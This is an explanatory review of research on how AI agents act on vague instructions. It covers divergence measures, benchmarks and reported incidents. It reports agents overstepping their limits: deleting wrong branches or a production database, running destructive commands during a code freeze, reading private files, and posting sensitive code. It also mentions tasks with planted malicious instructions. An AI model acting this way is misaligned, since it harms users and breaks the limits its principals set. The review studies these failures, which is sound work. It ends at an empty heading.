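# How AI agents interpret underspecified goals, and how far their interpretations diverge

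## Underspecified goals and how disagreement between readings is measured

An underspecified goal is an instruction that does not settle which action the person giving it wants, even with the available context. "Delete the old branch" is underspecified if a software project has two branches (separate lines of work on the same code) that a colleague might reasonably call old. People often give each other such instructions and mostly manage, because the listener knows the speaker or can ask. Misreadings are more serious with AI agents, because an agent that picks the wrong branch goes on to delete it. Most experiments on how agents interpret such instructions date from 2026. Armies have addressed the same problem for much longer with commander's intent, a short statement of an operation's purpose and desired end state that guides subordinates when the plan fails.

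An agent here is a language model that acts through tools in a loop. The model receives a goal and some context and writes an action, such as a shell command or a database query. The software around it, known as the scaffold, carries out the action and returns the result, and the model writes the next action. A run is one complete attempt at a task, started afresh. During a run, the agent has to settle on a reading, meaning one definite interpretation of the instruction. Divergence is the extent to which readings differ across runs given the same instruction.

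### Why the same instruction can lead to different actions

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, set out the mechanism for readers outside computer science. The model computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

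The software then usually draws the next token at random from these probabilities. Lowering the temperature, T, concentrates probability on the top-scoring token, and raising it spreads probability more evenly across the tokens. In the tutorial's toy example, a customer-support agent at temperature 1 looks up the order with probability 0.64, escalates the case with 0.20, asks for clarification with 0.14 and denies the request with 0.02. The probability of looking up the order rises to 0.87 at temperature 0.5 and falls to 0.45 at temperature 2.

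An unlikely draw during sampling may change only the wording of a chatbot's reply, but it can change an agent's tool call, and with it the result that comes back and what the model writes afterwards. For example, a database query for "active" records and one for "active or pending" records differ by only a few tokens but return different data.

Runs also differ in their inputs. Two runs may start with different retrieved documents or query a live database an hour apart. Even at temperature zero, where the software picks the top-scoring token instead of sampling, a hosted model can return different text for the same prompt. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces much of this to batching. Hydari and Iqbal explain that servers process many users' requests together, and the arithmetic for one prompt can shift very slightly depending on the others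 in its batch. If two tokens are nearly tied, that shift can change which one is picked.

When an instruction's wording and context single out one action, most sampled runs lead to that action, but when two actions fit about equally well, a small difference early in the run can determine which one the agent takes.

### What an instruction can leave out

*Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) calls a request underspecified when the request and its context together do not determine the intended sequence of actions. Linguistic ambiguity, by contrast, is a property of the words alone. "Delete the old branch" is well specified in a project with only one branch it could refer to, but becomes underspecified once someone creates a second.

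Earlier research focused on wording. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity*, collected 1,645 sentence pairs, many of them ambiguous, such as "John and Anna are married" (to each other or to other people). Nine people judged what followed from each ambiguous sentence, and their agreement was little better than chance, with a kappa of 0.12 on a scale where 1 is full agreement. Kappa rose to 0.67 once the researchers spelled out the possible readings. Much of the disagreement had therefore come from people reading the sentences differently. GPT-4, the best model tested, produced spelled-out readings that people accepted 32% of the time, but that figure is now out of date.

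It helps to distinguish three kinds of gap in the goals people give agents. A missing target leaves open which object the user means, as when someone who belongs to two teams says "Send the report to the team". A missing scope leaves open how far the action may go. "Tidy up my inbox" might mean archiving some newsletters or deleting ten years of mail. An unclear purpose leaves open what the result is for, and so what would count as a good one. "Write the summary", for example, doesn't specify the audience or the length. The team and summary examples come from *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a method for removing information from well-specified tasks.

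Test designers classify underspecification in slightly different ways. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) vary how clearly an instruction states the operation, the object and the scope of the action. They found that an unclear object was the main source of actions on the wrong target. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) sort gaps by whether they concern the goal, context or constraints, and by whether the information is ambiguous or missing. In one of their tasks, the full instruction is to report the precise number of lines in a file. The ambiguous version is to provide a suitable summary of the file, and the version with the goal missing names the file but no deliverable.

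Different gaps in the instructions lead to different failures. Huang and colleagues ran 48 tasks under seven conditions, with five models in four scaffolds and three runs of each combination, for a total of 20,160 runs. Gaps in the goal cut the share of completed tasks by 57.2 percentage points. Gaps in the constraints cut it by only 2.1 points, but the share of runs that stayed within the intended restrictions fell by 73 points. Gaps in context mostly made runs longer, adding about 66,600 tokens on average. Strict scoring inflates these losses. An agent that stopped to ask a question got no reply, so it was often scored as not finishing, and an agent could lose marks for breaking a rule it had never been given.

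The same caution applies to the finding that missing information lowered success more than ambiguous information did. Pu and colleagues observed that a vague phrase such as "the file" can be harder for agents than a missing detail, because they make a confident wrong assumption where the missing detail might have prompted a question. The two results are compatible, because when Huang and colleagues estimated what replies to the agents' questions would have added, the order reversed for goals, with missing information lowering success less than ambiguous information.

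### Misreading, lack of skill and disregard

Suppose the user meant branch A by "old" and the agent deleted branch B. The agent may have thought "old" meant B, which is a misreading. It may have settled on A and then got the command wrong, which is a failure of skill. Or it may have had every indication that the user meant A and still deleted B, perhaps because B was easier to remove. The repository looks the same in all three cases, but a more precise instruction directly addresses only the misreading.

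She and colleagues study only agents that misunderstand or assume too much, and set malicious behaviour aside as a separate concern. Their examples show that not all unintended errors come from misreading a vague request. In one, a user asks an agent to request $30 from Daniel, and the agent sends Daniel the money because it chose the wrong tool, although the instruction was clear. In another, a user tells an agent to "handle" a payment request without saying how, and the agent guesses that it should pay.

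To distinguish misreading from lack of skill, experimenters check whether agents can do the same task with full instructions. Pu and colleagues chose tasks on which agents had already shown this competence. For two of their three task collections, every reference model had to succeed in at least one of three runs. Huang and colleagues compared each run on a cut-down task with runs of the same model and scaffold on the full version. If an agent deletes the right branch when the instruction names it, and makes a mistake only when the name is left out, the missing name is the most likely cause.

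Neither design can detect whether an agent ignored what it had inferred about the user's wishes, because an agent inclined to do so might still obey an explicit order. Detecting this requires evidence of what the agent had concluded before it acted, such as its written reasoning, which may be incomplete.

### Ambiguity that depends on the model

The number of readings an instruction has also depends on who is reading it. *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, October 2026) distinguishes world ambiguity, the number of correct answers a question admits, from model ambiguity, the number of those answers a particular model can produce. Its example is the question of who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*, which has two correct answers, Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one. A model that knows about both films can give either answer, but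 a model that learned only about the 2016 film will answer "Scarlett Johansson" every time.

To estimate which answers a model has available, Tang and colleagues prompt it six times to list every plausible answer. For each candidate, the model writes a more precise question that only that candidate would answer, then answers the new question ten times. A candidate survives if the model gives it in at least 60% of the attempts. The number of survivors is a guide to whether the model should abstain (none), answer (one) or ask the user (more than one). On ambiguous trivia questions, larger models found more of the valid answers, but even the strongest fell well short of finding them all.

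These tests covered trivia and database queries, and they count only readings that the model can answer, so a second film is left out if the model knows it exists but doesn't know its cast. The same distinction applies to agents, except that an agent can also look for information it lacks. An agent that lists only the branches on its own machine may find one old branch and miss the other on the server. The instruction then has only one reading for that agent, and all its runs will agree. Agreement between runs is therefore weak evidence that an instruction was clear, and a less capable model can look more consistent than a better one because it had fewer readings available to it.

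### Agreement and entropy

To measure divergence, a researcher runs the agent repeatedly on one instruction, groups the runs by reading, and records the share p of runs in each group. The grouping step goes back to *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023), which studied written answers. If a model alternates between "Paris" and "It's Paris" when asked for the capital of France, its answer is the same each time, but a measure based on wording would count the variation as uncertainty. The paper's method samples several answers, places two in the same group if each implies the other (as judged by a smaller language model), and computes the entropy over the groups, which it calls semantic entropy. If "Paris" has probability 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1, the entropy is 1.36 bits over wordings and 0.47 bits over meanings. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models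 using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) developed the idea into a way to catch answers that are both arbitrary and wrong. Later work such as *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) divides the size of each group by the number of samples, and the same can be done with runs of an agent.

Two numbers describe the spread of readings. The first is the chance that two independent runs settle on the same reading, which is Σ p², where p is each reading's share of the runs. *Finite-Resolution Information from Collision Statistics* (Gates, 2026) gives the general rule that k independent runs all match with probability Σ pᵏ. The second number is the entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, which is zero when every run agrees, 1 bit when two readings split the runs evenly, and higher when more readings do.

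Take "Delete the old branch" again, and suppose that 70% of runs read it as branch A and 30% as branch B.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Two runs agree | 0.7² + 0.3² | 58% |
| Entropy over readings | −0.7 log₂ 0.7 − 0.3 log₂ 0.3 | 0.88 bits |
| Five runs all agree | 0.7⁵ + 0.3⁵ | 17% |

If each run has a 70% chance of producing the majority reading, five runs will include at least one different reading about five times in six. This assumes the runs are independent, which would not be true of five agents working in the same repository, where the first deletion changes what the others find.

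Two sets of runs can have the same agreement but different entropy. An even split between two readings gives 50% agreement and 1 bit of entropy. If one reading has 70% of the runs and nine rare ones share the remaining 30% equally, agreement is still 50%, but entropy is 1.83 bits. Agreement depends mostly on the common readings, while entropy is also sensitive to a long tail of rare ones, which may be the readings that matter when an agent can delete things.

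Small samples distort both measures. If ten runs split seven to three, squaring the shares gives 58%, but that counts each run as agreeing with itself. The unbiased estimate that Gates describes counts only pairs of separate runs, and 24 of the 45 pairs match, or 53%. Entropy estimates from few runs are too low on average. If the true split is 70 to 30, three runs will all match 37% of the time, which gives an entropy estimate of zero.

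Common success scores can hide divergence. Pass@3, for example, is the share of tasks solved in at least one of three runs. If an agent picks branch A in 70% of runs and the user meant A, pass@3 is 97%, even though all three runs succeed only 34% of the time. Agreement and entropy don't depend on which branch the user meant, so an agent that picks the wrong branch in every run scores perfect agreement and zero entropy.

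In *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) scored 16 measures of uncertainty on how well they separate good answers from bad ones, with 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for a random one. Semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning, scored 0.59 on clear questions and 0.44 when the researchers mixed in questions stripped of essential context. Answers can also vary without being wrong, as when a question has several right answers.

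Researchers disagree about when two readings count as the same. Tang and colleagues treat two interpretations as one if they lead to the same answer. Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026), in *From Answers to Interpretations*, object that different interpretations can share an answer by coincidence, and that one interpretation can produce different answers when the model's knowledge is unreliable. They compute entropy over interpretations directly, which detects ambiguous questions slightly better, scoring 63.3 against 60.9 on a scale where 50 is chance. Their objection also applies to agents. For example, "oldest by creation date" and "longest without changes" may identify the same branch today but different ones next month.

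Agent experiments usually group runs by what happened, because interpretations often leave no record. Pu and colleagues compare the end states of repeated runs and label a task divergent if some runs succeed and the end states differ. An agent that understands the task but fails by accident also produces a different end state, and their entry requirement of only one success in three allows many such failures. Some of the divergence seen with a cut-down instruction would therefore have appeared with the full one.

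## How coding agents act on vague operations instructions

Ji and colleagues published UnderSpecBench in July 2026 to measure what coding agents do when an instruction leaves out something they need. Its tasks come from DevOps, the work of building, releasing and running software, where a single command can delete a branch, restart a service or redirect a website's traffic.

### How the benchmark varies and scores a task

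UnderSpecBench has 69 task families, each based on a documented incident, a published security flaw or the known behaviour of a tool. Each family has 32 versions of its instruction, for a total of 2,208 prompts. The versions combine four levels of clarity about the intended operation, four levels of certainty about the target, and two levels of potential damage, which the researchers call blast radius. Within a family, all 32 versions use the same files and services, and the same single action counts as safe.

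For example, an agent might be working in a repository where only the branch login-fix-2024 is safe to delete. The clearest instruction might be "Delete the branch login-fix-2024 and leave every other branch alone," and the vaguest might be "Clear out the old one." A riskier version might ask the agent to force the deletion on the server that the whole team uses.

After each run, a program checks whether the agent made the intended change, whether it changed a wrong object, and whether the change went beyond the intended scope. A run is a safe success only if the agent made the intended change without changing a wrong object or exceeding the scope. It is an overstep if the agent changed a wrong object or went too far, even if it also did what the user wanted. For example, an agent that deletes login-fix-2024 along with two other branches has overstepped.

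If the program finds no action, a language model reads the agent's final message and classifies it as a question, a refusal or a deferral. A deferral means the agent stopped after an analysis, a plan or a dry run (a rehearsal that changes nothing). A human annotator labelled 100 of these messages without seeing the model's labels. The annotator agreed with the model on 85 messages and found seven too unclear to label.

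Ji and colleagues tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Codex-5.1-mini and DeepSeek-V4 in the OpenCode scaffold. They also tested Haiku in Claude Code and Codex-5.1-mini in Codex, the scaffolds made by the models' developers, Anthropic and OpenAI. Every run was fully autonomous, with no person approving commands.

### How often agents overstepped

The paper's headline figure is that agents crossed at least one boundary in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which they acted. Across all runs, including those that ended in a question or a deferral, the rate was 27.0% to 46.3%.

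| Scaffold and model | Acted | Safe success | Overstep | Overstep among runs that acted | Asked a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.7% | 19.8% | 27.9% | 58.5% | 38.3% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 57.5% | 25.3% | 32.2% | 56.0% | 10.5% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-V4 | 83.0% | 36.8% | 46.3% | 55.8% | 1.7% |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.4% | 21.4% | 27.0% | 55.8% | 44.5% |
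| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 48.1% | 15.5% | 32.6% | 67.8% | 31.8% |

All columns except the fifth show shares of all runs. In four of the five combinations, the agent overstepped in 56% to 59% of the runs in which it acted. These four differed much more in how often the agent acted. DeepSeek-V4 had the most safe successes and also the most oversteps, because it acted in 83% of runs and almost never asked.

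Ji and colleagues also report an under-completion rate, defined as the share of runs with neither the intended change nor an overstep. The published values, from 38.3% to 69.2%, can't follow that definition. Every run should be a safe success, an overstep or an under-completion, so the three rates should total 100%, but they add up to at least 115% in each combination.

### Why a vague target did most of the damage

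In runs where the agent acted, safe success fell from 67.9% when the target was clearest to 8.6% when it was vaguest, while actions on a wrong object rose from 9.6% to 75.1%. Vagueness about the operation had a weaker effect, reducing safe success from 50.9% to 29.4%.

Agents were only slightly less likely to act when targets were vaguer. They acted in 70.9% of runs with the clearest targets and 59.5% with the vaguest. Multiplying these rates by the success rates shows that, across all runs, safe successes fell from about 48% to 5%, while oversteps, in which the agent changed something it should have left alone, rose from about 23% to 54%.

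Among runs in which the agent acted, the share that exceeded the intended scope also rose, from 31.4% to 87.0%. This mostly reflects the same problem, because an agent that changes the wrong object has usually exceeded the intended scope too. The share of these runs that exceeded the scope without changing a wrong object fell from about 22% to 16%. Vague targets led agents to change the wrong objects, but there is no sign that they also led agents to make broader changes.

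Ji and colleagues use the agents' logs to explain the errors. When an instruction doesn't identify the target, the agent looks around its environment, finds something that plausibly fits, and acts on it without confirming that the user meant it. A vague verb does less harm because the rest of the instruction often still identifies the target. If a project has only one failed deployment, an agent told to "deal with the failed deployment" knows which deployment is meant, even if there is some doubt about what to do with it.

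*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark covering a wider range of coding work, also found agents acting on too little information. The most common fault was failing to read, or misreading, files that the task depended on. This happened in 21.67% to 33.33% of code-generation cases and in up to 98.5% of cases for tasks that involved interacting with the system. Agents also altered content they had not been asked to change.

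Part of the fall to 8.6% comes from how UnderSpecBench scores tasks. It credits the same single action for each task even when the instruction no longer says which object it concerns. An agent that acts on the vaguest wording will therefore often be wrong, however well it reasons, unless the environment shows which object is meant. Ji and colleagues also acknowledge that some actions scored as oversteps may have been defensible. The more telling result is that agents still acted in about six out of ten runs when they had so little information.

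### Potential damage barely changed behaviour

The agents were barely more cautious when the potential damage was high, whereas a careful engineer would hesitate longer over a command that could take down a live service than over one that affects a scratch file. They acted in 65.5% of runs when the potential damage was low and 64.0% when it was high. Among the runs in which they acted, the safe success rates were 42.4% and 43.0%, respectively. Refusals rose from 0.5% of low-damage runs to 1.0% of high-damage runs.

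These pooled figures are weighted towards DeepSeek-V4, which contributed the most runs and whose behaviour did not change. When the potential damage was greater, both combinations with Haiku acted about three percentage points less often, and Codex-5.1-mini in OpenCode five points less often. In Claude Code, Haiku's rate of asking rose from 42.0% to 47.1%. Some agents therefore became slightly more cautious, but much less so than when the target was unclear. The test of potential damage was also weaker, with two levels instead of four.

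How far a mistake spread depended on what the agent could access. Ji and colleagues distinguish tasks that change one bounded object, such as a branch or a release file, from tasks that go through a shared control plane (settings that govern many services at once). Agents exceeded the intended scope in 14.4% to 37.6% of runs on the first type. For control-plane tasks, the rate was 59.8% on deployment and traffic control and 77.2% on infrastructure, capacity and monitoring, although the last group contains only three task families. For example, an agent asked to quieten one noisy alert can edit a rule that covers every alert in the company.

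Ji and colleagues attribute this to the structure of the systems. Their explanation is plausible, but the comparison is between different tasks, and tasks that involve shared settings may also be harder to do correctly.

### When agents asked, and how scaffolds changed that

Agents that stopped usually asked a question or deferred, and rarely refused outright. Refusals never exceeded 2.5% of runs in any combination.

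The agents asked more often as the target became vaguer. Ji and colleagues suggest that a missing target is easy to ask about because the agent can see the candidates and ask which one the user means. A vague operation gives the agent nothing as specific to ask about, and a warning of damage doesn't identify a missing fact.

The results for vague operations only partly fit this explanation. Haiku in Claude Code asked in 30.2% of runs when the operation was clearest, then in 33.9%, 63.1% and 49.6% at the three successively vaguer levels. The drop at the vaguest level fits the explanation, but Haiku still asked much more often there than at the clearest level.

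Codex-5.1-mini's behavior also varied with the scaffold. It asked in 31.8% of runs in the Codex scaffold and 10.5% in OpenCode, but deferred more often in OpenCode, in 25.7% of runs compared with 18.6% in Codex. Haiku asked often in both of its scaffolds, in 44.5% of runs in Claude Code and 38.3% in OpenCode. Ji and colleagues conjecture that Codex makes asking easier by giving the model an explicit tool for asking the user questions. They didn't test this by adding such a tool to OpenCode or removing it from Codex, and the two scaffolds differ in other ways.

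Codex-5.1-mini asked more questions in Codex than in OpenCode, but it overstepped about as often (32.6% of runs against 32.2%) and had fewer safe successes (15.5% against 25.3%). The extra questions seem to have replaced deferrals and safe actions more than harmful ones. Asking a question ended the run without credit for success, so the scores don't reflect what the agent might have achieved with an answer. Later experiments with simulated users measure that gain.

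The benchmark is a stress test of agents working without supervision, so its rates don't predict how often accidents happen in practice. Companies often require a person to approve risky commands, and an agent can ask people or check records to help identify a vague target.

### Do stronger models do better?

Claude Haiku 4.5 and Codex-5.1-mini are small models that many users choose for speed and cost. *VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested four stronger models in November 2026 on 150 coding tasks with harmless requests. On average, the agents completed 95.1% of the tasks correctly, but they completed only 37.0% without causing a specific kind of unintended harm.

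In one task, an agent must write a script that appends one file's contents to another and renumbers the lines. The original instructions require the script to work when run several times, and the altered version adds that it should not append content already merged. One agent met this requirement by having the script empty the source file after copying it. The merged file was correct, so a test of the task alone would pass, but the user had never asked for the source file to be emptied.

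How Chen and colleagues found these tasks greatly affects what the 37% means. A model slightly changed an existing task, either by loosening a constraint or by giving the agent more discretion, and wrote a test for a harm that might follow. A weaker agent then attempted the altered task. If the agent failed the task or completed it without causing the harm, the model revised its proposal, up to a limit of five attempts. The researchers kept only cases in which the agent both completed the task and caused the harm. From 1,046 such cases, they selected the 150 that language-model judges rated highest for quality.

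Every task had therefore already led at least one agent to cause harm, so the figure doesn't show how often strong models cause harm in ordinary use. It does show that many traps found with weaker models still work on stronger ones. Of the four models, Claude Opus 4.8 most often completed the task but caused the harm, doing so in 72% of cases, compared with 56% for the newer Claude Opus 5, 54% for GPT-5.5 Pro and 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

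### The PocketOS deletion and other reported incidents

The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of failures involving AI, lists a 2026 case in which an agent reportedly deleted the production database of the company PocketOS. The agent was running on Claude Opus 4.6 in the coding tool Cursor. Ji and colleagues cite the case.

The deletion at PocketOS doesn't by itself show that a vague instruction was to blame. The agent may instead have disregarded a known limit or lacked skill. Two other entries in the catalogue illustrate these alternatives. In one, an agent made by the company Replit reportedly ran destructive commands during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the software. In the other, Google's Gemini CLI reportedly deleted a user's files after misinterpreting a sequence of commands. More precise requests might not have prevented either incident.

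Public reports are also a poor guide to how common such failures are. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, searched 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents and found 4,367 that described an agent handling a delegated task in a way the user hadn't expected. They identified 23 types of failure, including exceeding the authority the user had granted. They warn that people post about unusual or frustrating experiences and leave out routine ones. In a follow-up study, 73 experienced users rated the more severe failures as harder to notice, which suggests that some serious oversteps are never reported.

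### Acting beyond what the user authorised

In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 44 documented cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user authorised. They turned these into 44 test tasks, then created another 242 by varying the setting, the stakes or the pressure on the agent. The resulting benchmark, AuthorizationBench, appeared in October 2026 and covers ten areas, including many outside coding, such as office work, travel, finance and healthcare.

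Each task comes with an "authorization contract" made up of the user's instruction, the criteria for completing the task, and a list of actions that the instruction doesn't authorise. In one task, the user asks an agent to diagnose a compilation error and lets it read an online forum. The agent finds the correct fix, but along the way it uses the user's account to post a reply containing sensitive code, which the instruction didn't authorise.

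This is a gap in scope like the one in "Tidy up my inbox", except that most people would probably agree on where the limit lies. The agent has to infer the limit because the software doesn't enforce it. Zhang and colleagues deliberately left the unauthorised actions technically possible and made sure that the agent could complete every task without them. A simulated user was available throughout to answer clarifying questions and turn down proposals that went too far, but it never volunteered where the limit was.

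Zhang and colleagues ran every task once in each of the 24 combinations of four models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3), two levels of reasoning effort and three scaffolds, for a total of 6,864 runs. Agents took at least one of the listed unauthorised actions in 19.2% of runs, and the rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% across the combinations. A language model judged whether each action had occurred, and a human annotator agreed with it on 97 of 100 runs.

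That overall rate includes tasks in which someone had planted malicious instructions in the material the agent read. Zhang and colleagues report a separate rate for 87 tasks with ordinary pressures, each matched with a malicious counterpart. Agents went beyond their authorisation in 23.5% of runs on these ordinary tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest rate (18.4%), followed by Gemini 3.8 Flash (21.6%), Claude Sonnet 5 (25.1%) and GLM 5.3 (28.7%). Rates varied less across the three scaffolds, from 22.4% to 24.6%.

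The study's design doesn't support Zhang and colleagues' conclusion, drawn from the overall rate, that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to exceed its authorisation on one of them. All the tasks are based on cases in which an agent had already gone too far, so they probably tempt agents to overstep more than everyday requests do. On the other hand, the judge checked only for the actions on each task's list and would have missed any other overstep.

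Agents went beyond their authorisation in 19.1% of the runs in which they completed the task, almost exactly the rate across all runs. Reasoning effort also made little difference, with a rate of 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort.

The stakes also made little difference, much as in UnderSpecBench. Zhang and colleagues compared 91 pairs of tasks in which the unauthorised action directly harmed safety or privacy in one task but not in the other. Agents took the action in 17.9% of runs when it was harmful and 20.8% when it wasn't, a difference that could be due to chance. Only Gemini 3.8 Flash took it clearly less often when it was harmful (17.9% against 24.4%).

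In some of these failures, the agent seems to understand the request. In one run, a user asked Gemini 3.8 Flash to find the quarter's target figure in its workspace. The agent listed running processes, searched the home directory outside the workspace and read a private finance file, and it was still exploring when it ran out of steps. It seems to have understood which figure the user wanted but not where it was allowed to look.

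Agents consulted the simulated user before finishing in 31.8% of all runs. They exceeded their authorisation in 14.0% of those runs, compared with 21.6% of the others. The difference persisted after the researchers adjusted for model, scaffold, reasoning effort and area of work. Asking may not have caused the difference, because agents may have been more likely to ask on tasks where the limit was easier to see. Claude Sonnet 5 consulted the user in 45.6% of its runs, more than any other model, yet it had the second-highest rate of unauthorised actions under ordinary pressure.

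## How much repeated runs differ when the task is clear

Runs of the same agent differ even when the instruction is clear. Several experiments from 2026 measure this difference, which provides a baseline for the divergence seen with vague instructions.

### Ten runs on each of 200 questions

*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026) tested four models on 200 questions from HotpotQA, a collection of questions that require facts from more than one document. A typical question might ask which of two magazines was founded first. The agent could search for document titles, open a document or submit a final answer. Eight of the ten paragraphs available for each question were irrelevant. Each model attempted every question ten times at temperature 0.7, for 8,000 runs in total.

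Mehta recorded the sequence of actions in each of the ten runs and counted the distinct sequences. The count is 1 if all ten sequences are identical and 10 if no two are.

| Model | Distinct sequences in ten runs | Correct, all questions | Correct, at most two sequences | Correct, four or more sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.3 | 81.5% | 86.4% | 60.3% |
| GPT-5 | 2.4 | 79.6% | 85.9% | 53.1% |
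| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.2 | 72.2% | 86.5% | 41.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.2 | 73.7% | 82.3% | 64.7% |

Repeated runs often diverge early. Llama's runs had diverged by the second step on about half the questions, compared with 4% to 6% for Claude and GPT-5. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), which covers 60,000 runs on coding tasks, also reports that runs often diverge within the first few percent of their tokens.

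Sampling explains only part of the difference between runs. At temperature zero, on 20 of the questions, Claude and Gemini took the same path in all five runs, but GPT-5 averaged 1.4 different paths and Llama 2.3. In *WatchPoint* (2026), a test of web development, one model got different pass/fail results on 113 of 980 tasks across two temperature-zero runs with the same setup.

### Consistency and correctness

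All four models were right more often on questions where their runs took at most two paths. Difficulty accounts for much of this, because models answer easy questions correctly more often and approach them more consistently. After Mehta adjusted for difficulty, the link was still clear for Gemini, weak for GPT-5 and Llama, and absent for Claude.

On the 36 hardest questions, consistency did not indicate a correct answer. In 61 of the 144 pairs of model and question (four models, 36 questions), the runs took at most two paths. Under Mehta's grading, the majority answer was wrong in 52 of those 61. About 30% of the 52 were correct but worded differently from the answer key, such as "Kelly Osbourne" for "Kelly Lee Osbourne", so roughly 36 were real mistakes.

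The error rate is high partly because Mehta classed a question as hard if the four models together got it right in fewer than 40% of runs, so most answers to these questions had to be wrong. The models' consistent behavior on these questions is more informative. In those cases, a user who reran the agent to check its work would have seen little sign of a problem.

### Why runs agree on a mistake

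Runs of one model use the same weights, prompt and documents. If the model strongly favours a wrong search at the start, sampling will rarely produce a different one, so most runs will build on the same wrong document.

Claude's errors tended to recur on the same questions, so taking the majority answer of three runs improved accuracy only slightly, from 81.5% to 82.2%. If the errors had fallen at random across questions and runs, the majority answer would have been right 91% of the time. Discarding answers on which the runs disagreed barely helped Gemini, but it worked better for Claude, GPT-5 and Llama. For those three models, answers on which all three runs agreed were right 87% to 88% of the time, but they covered only 54% to 62% of questions.

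Looking for disagreement between runs would miss a larger share of the mistakes made by Claude, the more consistent model. Its runs took at most two paths on 61% of the questions it got wrong, compared with 25% for Llama.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) found the same problem in written answers to graduate-level science questions with four options. Even when at least 80% of GPT-4.1's 50 answers to a question agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was less consistent but slightly more accurate. Newer models are far better at science questions, so the 48% is out of date, but the results show that a model can become more consistent without becoming more accurate.

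Different models also share mistakes. In *Taxi* (2026), four agents running on different models judged whether warnings from security scanners were genuine. All four were wrong about 574 warnings, compared with about 120 expected if their errors were independent. Nearly half of the 574 came from one repository. The answer key calls most of the warnings there false alarms, but the code looks exploitable, so the key may be wrong. Without that repository, the four agents still shared 309 errors, compared with about 65 expected. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) looks at six science questions on which four models unanimously gave an answer marked wrong. Two of those answers were right, and the other four came from an assumption or rule of thumb that the models shared.

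### Similar tools, different arguments

Unlike HotpotQA agents, which only look things up, the agents in Yagubyan's *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) also send emails and create calendar events. Six models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, attempted 19 tasks ten times each, or 1,140 runs in total. The tools were simulations that always returned the same output for the same input, so the variation came from the models.

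Yagubyan's tool sequence similarity compares the lists of tools that two runs called. It is 1 minus the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one list into the other, divided by the length of the longer list. Suppose one run searches the inbox, looks up a contact and creates an event, while another skips the lookup. The lists differ by one deletion and the longer one has three calls, so the similarity is 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67.

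Argument consistency compares the details (arguments) that the runs gave the tools at each step. It is the number of details two calls share, divided by the number of different details across both. If two emails have the same recipient and subject but different text, they share two of four different details and score 0.5. A step where the runs call different tools usually scores zero.

Across all tasks, including four deliberately vague ones such as "Get me ready for the investor call," tool sequence similarity averaged 0.87 and argument consistency 0.69. The scores were 0.89 and 0.72 on the 15 clear tasks, compared with 0.79 and 0.52 on the vague ones. The vague tasks were not shortened versions of the clear ones, so vagueness may not explain the whole difference.

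The variation in arguments seems to have been mostly harmless. Agents varied the wording of searches or the text of messages, and argument consistency had no detectable link with success. Tool choice mattered more. Runs were correct 90.2% of the time when tool sequence similarity was at least 0.90, and 61.2% of the time when it was lower. The grading exaggerates this contrast because it automatically failed any run that left out a required tool.

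Arguments matter much more when an instruction leaves out the target. If one run deletes branch A and another deletes branch B, both use the same tool, and only the argument differs. Yagubyan's clear tasks mostly named the person or event concerned, so their harmless variation is weak evidence about such cases. In *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency*, Abichandani, Chong and colleagues (2026) propose a measure that counts two calls with equivalent arguments as agreement, two whose arguments lead to different outcomes as full disagreement, and unclear cases as half a disagreement.

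### When different answers are all adequate

*Variability Need Not Imply Error* (Ilia and Aziz, 2024) argues that a model whose answers vary is not necessarily struggling. Asked "What is a date?", a model might describe a fruit in one run, a calendar day in another and a romantic meeting in a third, and all three answers would be adequate. Another model might repeat the same nonsense every time and appear certain. Ilia and Aziz therefore estimate the share of a model's answers that are adequate under some plausible reading of the question. In their tests on OPT, an old family of models, this share predicted correct answers better than semantic entropy did.

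Mehta's results partly support them. Llama took four or more paths on 104 questions, and its majority answer was still right on about 73% of those. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, accept that variety is useful in a brainstorming agent. Their example of harmful variation is a customer-service agent that approves a refund in three runs and denies the same request in two.

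The objection applies better to explanations than to actions. A user who asks what a date is can read all three answers and pick one. The instruction "Delete the old branch" may also have two reasonable readings, but the user wants only one branch deleted. An agent that always chooses a reasonable reading could still delete the wrong branch in 30% of runs. Variation is therefore weak evidence of incompetence, but users still need to know about it before they let an agent act.

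### Newer models

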